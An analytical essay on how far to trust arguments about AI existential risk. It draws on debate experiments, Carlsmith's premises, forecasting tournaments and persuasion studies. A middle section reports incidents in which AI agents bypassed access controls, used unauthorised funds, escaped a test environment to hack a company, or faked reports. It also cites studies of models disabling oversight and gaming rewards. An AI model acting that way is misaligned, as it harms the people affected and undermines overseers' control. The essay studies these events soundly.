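The essay begins with a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments, because they would accept an argument but not its conclusion. Alexander thinks this habit often protects people. He once found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient histories convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing. Other unorthodox historians persuaded him too, although their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should accept what most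 historians believe.

The case for this policy is strong when someone can't tell good arguments from bad. Suppose Ana finds 90% of sound arguments in some field convincing, but also 85% of unsound ones. Finding an argument convincing should then multiply her odds that it is sound by only about 1.06. If only one in a hundred unorthodox theories in that field has a sound argument behind it, and she finds the argument for a new one convincing, she should still be almost 99% sure that the argument is unsound. Fraudsters and cults could also easily exploit a person who acted on every argument they couldn't answer.

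But she would also ignore the sound arguments. Alexander is glad that some people don't follow the policy, since someone has to take strange ideas seriously for the good ones to spread. Experts are worth deferring to partly because they change their minds when they hear good arguments. Deferring is also harder on subjects such as AI risk, where experts disagree widely.

Declining to act doesn't always avoid the question either, because an official who has to choose between two shutdown rules acts on some view of the risk whichever she picks. If the argument for catastrophe leaves her with a probability of 0.108, the danger may justify a precaution even though she thinks the argument is probably wrong. Declining to act is a more useful policy for drastic or irreversible steps, such as giving up a career or breaking the law, when the only reason for them is an argument she can't assess.

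### One advocate or two

Courts deal with clever arguers by hearing one from each side. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but he notes that hard questions often have more than two sides. Researchers have tested the idea because people may one day have to judge claims by AI systems that know more than they do. In "debate", two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a person decides which answer is right. Debate is usually compared with "consultancy", in which a single system defends an answer that may be right or wrong.

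For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a participant judged whether a factual claim was true, such as one about how well homemade masks work, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds questioning either two copies of the language model GPT-4o assigned to opposite sides or a single copy assigned to one side, and judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions with two copies and 448 with one.

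| Correct judgements, before and after | Two advocates | One advocate |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Having two advocates worked better overall than having one, mainly because judges were misled less often. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one advocate and 8.6% with two. They also changed their answers less often with two advocates (24% of sessions against 38%), so the benefit didn't come from more persuasion. Among sceptical judges, the difference in final accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

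The results also give a rough measure of how strongly being convinced by an advocate indicates that the advocate is right. When a single advocate argued against a judge's answer, the judge gave it up 75% of the time if it was wrong and 51% of the time if it was right. Judges were therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to give up their answer when the advocate was right as when it was wrong. A judge who initially thought the advocate equally likely to be right or wrong should have been only about 60% sure that it was right after it changed her mind. However, the advocates cited sources that the judges may never have seen, so this was not a test of argument alone.

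When judges hear from only one advocate, a more skilful advocate can make them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers, whichever side the advisers were on, and became less accurate as a result. The story of the clever arguer would lead us to expect this.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People made 507 judgements in the experiments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only somewhat better than guessing between the two answers. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). In most tests with weaker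 AI models as judges, debate brought no comparable gain.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people with a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise could easily have been due to chance. So even if Ana hears both sides of one dispute about AI and judges it well, she can't assume that this will help her judge the next one.

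## Which parts of the case for AI risk rest on argument and which on observation

Ana can judge a long argument about AI more easily one step at a time, because observations may support some steps while others depend entirely on reasoning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the source of his 5% estimate, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives a credence to each.

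### Six premises and their product

Each premise is about what will happen by 2070, and each credence is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. "Power" means whatever helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, computers or influence.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research, hacking or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. (65%)
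2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total. (65%)
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
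6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. (95%)

Multiplying the six credences gives about 5%, which is Carlsmith's credence that all six premises are true. He would have added a percentage point or two because a catastrophe of this kind could also happen if some of the premises were false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

He never thought the numbers were precise. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high credences for the premises, the results ranged from about 1% to 40%.

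### Whether long chains understate the risk

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make almost any conclusion look improbable. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith accepts that it is a real danger.

One cause is that people fail to imagine the earlier premises coming true. To judge premise 5, Ana has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite everyone's reasons to prevent it. If she judges it from today's world, her number will probably be too low. Suppose she gives two premises 0.4 each when she considers them separately, but would give the second 0.8 if she knew the first was true. Her credence in both should be 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Multiplying the separate figures would give 0.16.

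People may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise a probability above 0.8 can give at most 0.33 to five premises together, 0.11 to ten and 0.01 to twenty. A critic could then make any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide steps that also have to be true, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. He restated his six-premise argument with three premises and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is only weak confirmation, since he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

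Dividing the argument into premises also shows what a high estimate requires. For six equally likely premises to give 50%, each needs a credence of about 0.89. Someone who puts the risk at 50% must be roughly that confident in the steps, or expect a catastrophe to come about in some other way. The method is better for locating a disagreement than for producing a total anyone should trust. If Ana accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers except that she gives premise 3 a credence of 0.8, her estimate is double his, and she knows which claim she has to defend.

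### What supports each premise

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, sorted the claims behind premises like these by their kind of support. Hadshar found strong observational evidence of "specification gaming", in which a system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. In one boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, an AI player circled to collect points instead of heading for the finish.

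The case for expecting AI systems to seek power was mostly theoretical. More resources help with almost any goal, and researchers had proved that for most goals, certain idealised agents do best by keeping many options open. Those proofs apply to a real system only if it pursues goals in a similar way, and Hadshar knew of no convincing example of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Hadshar also interviewed six researchers working on AI existential risk, none of them sceptics. Several said observations were only a small part of why they were worried.

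The evidence has changed since then. The table gives the main support for each premise at the end of 2026.

| Premise | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Capable planning systems are possible | Observed abilities |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | What companies are already doing |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | Observed misbehaviour, analogy, and reasoning about future systems |
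| 4. Some will do great damage | Reasoning from much smaller incidents |
| 5. Humanity will permanently lose power | Analogy, and reasoning about systems nobody has built |
| 6. This will be a catastrophe | Moral judgement |

Premises 1 and 2 have moved furthest from argument to observation. Companies are building systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and some of these systems have broken into real computer networks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

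Suppose Ana treats the first two premises as settled and keeps Carlsmith's numbers for the other four. Her estimate is then 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. She has nearly doubled the original 5% without changing her mind about whether such systems would be dangerous. Any further change has to come from those four premises.

Premise 5 is furthest from anything observed. A common analogy is that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. He also expects people to respond to early failures, as some countries did when they cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

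### What the incidents of 2026 add

The new observations bear mostly on premises 3 and 4. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its written reasoning had repeatedly included doubts about whether this was ethical. Another, which needed to make a payment to complete a task, used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have found the wallet's details.

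Both models gained access or money to achieve some other end, as the theoretical argument about power predicts. But power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense also includes trying to keep power, and one payment for one task is weak evidence of that.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because this helped them do well on the test. Transformer, a publication about AI, called this a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control, even though the models were pursuing only a narrow goal. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. These judgements are compatible, because a system can escape its developers' control without a long-term plan.

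The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that the automated graders in earlier training runs had rewarded successful cheating. If so, better grading might prevent similar incidents. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. However, on 6 October one of its automated graders itself tried to upload fraudulent reports. In September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the company had said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

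Such incidents are hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the exercise, had deliberately given the model internet access, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports only four serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, which did not cover the institute's tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review. All four incidents occurred in hacking tests where the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.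 Ana can't work out from either figure how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

The number of known incidents also depends on how well companies look for them. An earlier search by Anthropic missed the fourth incident, and OpenAI did not learn of three June incidents until August or September.

Suppose Ana starts with Carlsmith's 0.4 for premise 3. She thinks there was a 0.9 chance of seeing incidents like these by now if the premise is true. If it is false, she puts the chance at 0.6, since badly designed rewards could cause them even if such problems are easy to fix. Her credence in the premise should rise to 0.5, which takes her overall estimate from about 10% to 12%. The incidents give her much less reason to revise premise 5, because none came close to a trillion dollars of damage and people were able to stop the systems involved.

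Reassuring conclusions also need several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its assessment of misalignment. One is that severe, pervasive and so far undetected misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. But the report also says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

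Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this reasoning for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If today's systems are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason for confidence will weaken as they improve, so Ana can't simply apply a low estimate to the next generation.

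### The case against giving a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting the risk at a number like 5% or 12%. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar drivers whose accidents are on record. No comparable set exists for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

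A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no theory of these works as well. Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record of predicting elections can't show that a forecaster's judgement is reliable for an event so unlike anything before it.

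They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. But a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess written as a percentage is not one.

The philosopher David Hume made a more general case against such reasoning in the eighteenth century. He argued that we learn what causes what only from experience. The first person to see water could not have worked out from its transparency and fluidity that it would drown him. "A superintelligent system would take power from humanity" is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody has experience of such systems. Hume also warned against long chains of reasoning about practical affairs, saying that something is sure to happen that upsets them.

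Several premises in the case for AI risk generalise from experience, such as that people and animals pursuing a goal tend to resist interference, or that rewards often produce behaviour nobody intended. Without such observations, Hume's point would be decisive. We can use pure argument to work out what these generalisations together imply, but not to establish that they still hold for systems far more capable than any we have observed. Hume's objection is strong on that question, and it is equally strong against a confident prediction that such systems will be safe.

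### Whether the theory could fail a test

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint, that some people who predict disaster protect their theory from contrary evidence. The three are founders of the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. The paper criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that AI systems built with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

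Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about present systems, so that observations could count against it. They do not demand to see a dangerous superintelligence first. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations their training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour reveals little about a system's motives, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we should not believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

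They also think the alarming behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares do cite, such as blackmail and cheating in tests, looks human rather than alien. They reject the comparison between training and evolution because evolution can influence a brain only through genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network.

Conservation of expected evidence supports part of this complaint. If bad behaviour would raise Ana's credence in danger, good behaviour has to lower it, though not necessarily by as much. Suppose she thinks a certain test would reveal bad behaviour with probability 0.3 if AI is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe. Bad behaviour would triple her odds of danger, while good behaviour would multiply them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. So Yudkowsky and Soares may treat friendliness as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely. Good results on ten independent tests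 of this kind would cut her odds to about a twelfth of their starting value. In practice the tests would not be independent, because developers train most systems in similar ways and a flaw in the method could affect them all.

Some dangers would show up only late, though. A reader of Barnett and colleagues objected that certain behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term aims that conflict with ours might behave well for years after its release, because seizing power too early would lead people to correct it.

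Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 0.8 to "AI is safe", 0.1 to "AI is dangerous and will soon show it" and 0.1 to "AI is dangerous but will behave well until late". Years of good behaviour would rule out the second possibility, so her total credence in danger would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. More good behaviour of the same kind would not lower it further. Her credence in the late danger would rise from 0.1 to 0.11, but only because she had ruled out the second possibility. The original 0.1 would have to come from argument.

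More revealing tests could still change the case for AI risk. Fortune reports that when Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, strongly instructed several models to pursue a goal, some tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers. This shows that models can hide what they are doing. It is weaker evidence that any of them has its own aim to hide, because the researchers supplied the goal.

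Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems over successive versions, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. The incidents at OpenAI partly support this view, because the company changed its procedures. But OpenAI sometimes took months to discover what its models had done, and a more capable system could do much more harm in that time.

### Acting without an estimate

Carlsmith points out that we often bet on the future through our actions, even when we make no explicit forecast. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would be certain to prevent a possible $1 trillion loss. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of that loss is above one in a thousand. An official who rejects it because every estimate is unreliable has acted as if the probability were lower.

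Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this reasoning would also justify spending money on defences against an alien invasion. That is a strong objection when the only reason to worry about a danger is that nobody can rule it out. Ana has more reason than that to worry about AI, because companies are building the systems in question and some of these systems have already escaped from test environments.

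Low estimates need support as well. No reference class yields an estimate of one in a million or of one in ten, and both estimates need the usual allowance for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor think published estimates are probably too high, partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make forecasts about it. Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried. This selection is a good reason to discount their testimony, but it does not establish the right number. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk might arrive too late to be useful.

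A measure that helps society withstand many kinds of disaster may be worth taking whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The case for a drastic measure, such as halting AI development, depends much more on how large the risk is.

### Reporting belief and plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends also reporting "belief" and "plausibility". Belief here means the strength of the evidence for a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

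Suppose you have seen three sides of a die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen.

Lohn asks experts to divide a total of 1 into certainty that an AI catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N). Two experts could therefore both give a probability of 0.25 but report very different amounts of ignorance.

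| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Experts who give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe might still agree about how strong the case for one is. Lohn discusses a study in which a worried group put the probability at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Both groups could have had a belief of 0.0005 that a catastrophe will happen, if their belief that it won't (N) was 0.4995 for the sceptics and only 0.0015 for the worried group. They would then have disagreed about the case against a catastrophe and about how much they didn't know. Judging by the reasons the groups gave, Lohn thinks they probably differed about the case for a catastrophe too.

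This method suits a subject where observation supports only some steps. Ana could report fairly high belief that AI systems will take unauthorised actions, and low belief but high plausibility for premise 5. However, the method can give absurd results. Suppose an expert has one slight reason to expect a catastrophe and none to expect safety, so that C is 0.01, N is 0 and I is 0.99. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 1, even though the expert knows almost nothing.

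Combining experts' estimates is also awkward. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty of safety, and on how conflict between the experts is handled. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

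| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of safety, Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of safety, Yager's rule | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can know. The official's decision also remains difficult. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above 0.05, she would reject it if she relied on the belief of 0.001 and adopt it if she relied on the plausibility of 0.997. She would know much better how little evidence she had, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give her ignorance.

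## Experiments on whether arguments change estimates of AI risk

The worried and sceptical groups whose estimates (0.25 and 0.001) Lohn reanalysed had spent two months trying to understand each other in an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. Experiments like this give some idea of how often arguments change people's minds, but they can't prove that a particular change was rational, since nobody knows the true risk. Even so, some of the responses are easier to defend than others.

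### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The institute had already tried something similar with more people. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. About half were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives for forecasting accurately and for writing explanations that helped others do the same.

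*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's estimates in four months of discussion. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%.

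They say this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. The overestimate is hard to explain without bias. But the gap between their own short-run and long-run forecasts could arise without it, because someone who thinks that only very advanced systems will be dangerous should expect little trouble in the next few years.

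Bayesians can also still disagree after hearing the same arguments. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both accept an argument that doubles the odds. They should move to 40% and 0.2%, which are further apart in percentage points. To reach 25%, the second person would need arguments that multiply the odds by 333. So a lasting gap isn't evidence that anyone reasoned badly. It would be more troubling if people heard good arguments that were new to them and didn't change their estimates at all.

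### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers thought participants in the tournament had too little time to absorb the case for AI risk, since they were also answering dozens of other questions. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Members of the two groups held video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's views, and they argued in writing between calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

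| | Median hours spent | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 31 | 25% | 20% |

These are probabilities that AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined here as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of people.

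Argument explained little of even this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI shortly after the release of GPT-4, which was an observation they could conditionalize on. One of these three had dropped from 60% to 30%. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth had come to better understand how often other species died out after humans arose, which might have been due to an argument, new facts or both. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

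This result is less surprising given how the institute chose the participants. It recruited sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, where four months of argument had failed to worry them. The worried participants were specialists who had probably already heard most of the usual objections. Hearing an argument again shouldn't change the credence of someone who has already taken it into account. But a stubborn person's credence wouldn't change either, so we can't tell from the estimates alone whether the participants had already taken the arguments into account or were just stubborn.

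Both groups in the study could summarise each other's arguments well. They also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates the most on average. One was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. By conservation of expected evidence, their estimate should fall to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen. The sceptics were not simply refusing to learn, since one finding would multiply their estimate by ten.

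But this crux, one of the best that anyone found, would narrow the difference between the middle pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought agreement.

The two groups were closer on some long-term questions than in their headline estimates. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They also differed over how often AI systems would develop deadly goals,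 how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. According to the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, which lists work by one of the researchers, the 2025 journal version covers two such studies, and the groups did not change their long-term estimates in either.

The two groups still disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The worried participants were more willing to rely on them, while the sceptics doubted that they help to predict the future. If the sceptics are right, it was reasonable for them to stick to their estimates, following something like Alexander's policy of not acting on arguments he can't judge. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the worried group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another reader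 answered that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. That explains why the worried group relies on theory, but it gives the sceptics no reason to find such arguments more reliable.

People may find it hard to change their beliefs even when they choose to work with their opponents. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars who had done so whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Most of these scholars had new data to respond to, because they had designed studies together to test their competing predictions, while the groups arguing about AI mostly had each other's reasoning.

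### An hour at Harvard

People who know less about AI risk seem easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

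Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Of those 89, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change, because it rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints.

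| How much they had known about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had known nothing at all.)

This is roughly what we should see if people were responding sensibly to argument. The talk could show newcomers a logical connection or a possibility they had never considered. Self-described experts had probably heard the arguments already, so raising their estimates would have meant counting the same arguments twice. The wide answer ranges also hide small changes, since an expert who went from 45% to 55% would have given the same answer both times.

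Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher estimates. If the talk had simply taught newcomers what the experts already knew, the newcomers' estimates should have ended up near the experts', but they ended up higher. Perhaps the experts knew good replies that the newcomers hadn't heard. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to one counterargument from the conversation, that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their estimates, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

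The study has more basic limits. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50% before the talk. No control group heard a different talk, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of a persuasive speaker, a sympathetic crowd or answering the same question twice. Attendees might also have felt expected to give a higher number, although the survey was anonymous. They rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, when people surprised by the talk might have remembered knowing less than they did. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

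### Why a whole room can move the same way

The audience's shift can be consistent with conservation of expected evidence even though 29 people moved up and only six moved down. The rule concerns what each person could expect before the talk, and everyone in the room heard the same one. Suppose every attendee starts at 0.50 and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Soares will make a strong case, which would move them to 0.62, and a 0.6 chance that he will make a weak one, which would move them to 0.42. The average is 0.4 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.42, or 0.50, so they all satisfy the rule. If his case turns out to be strong, they all go up together. The 29 rises are therefore more like one surprise than 29 separate ones, much as 29 neighbours who looked at the same empty driveway would all become more confident that its owner was away.

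Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people's answers tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move up or down. This is good evidence that the event changed people's answers, but it isn't evidence about whether they should have changed.

To test whether people break the rule, researchers would have to follow them through many talks. An audience usually knows from the poster which side a speaker is on. So if people's estimates rose on average after alarming speakers and fell on average after reassuring ones, they could have predicted those changes and should have allowed for them in advance, unless a run of speakers made better arguments than anyone had reason to expect. An easier test would be to ask people before a talk what they expect their estimate to be afterwards.

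### What AI experts had already heard

The Harvard results fit the idea that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defends a version of this idea for people who work in AI. Field surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of opinion. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future systems as agents that people might be unable to control.

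Experts who thought of AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, and Tom's reasoning about off switches is an example. Among experts who knew a fair amount about "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

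Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and some make it their career. The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and stayed near 0.1%, which is evidence against unfamiliarity as a general explanation.

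Field also gave each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't discuss existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. People may also have had good reason not to change their opinions after reading for less than five minutes. One complained of finding "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and a vivid story alone shouldn't raise anyone's credence much.

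### Facts and reasoning in conversations with AI

None of these studies separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of the new facts that came with it. Research on conspiracy theories comes closer. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then tried to talk them out of it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

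| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoned rebuttal | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one, though the experiment could have missed differences of up to about half the standard effect. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard conversation, 11.8 points after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

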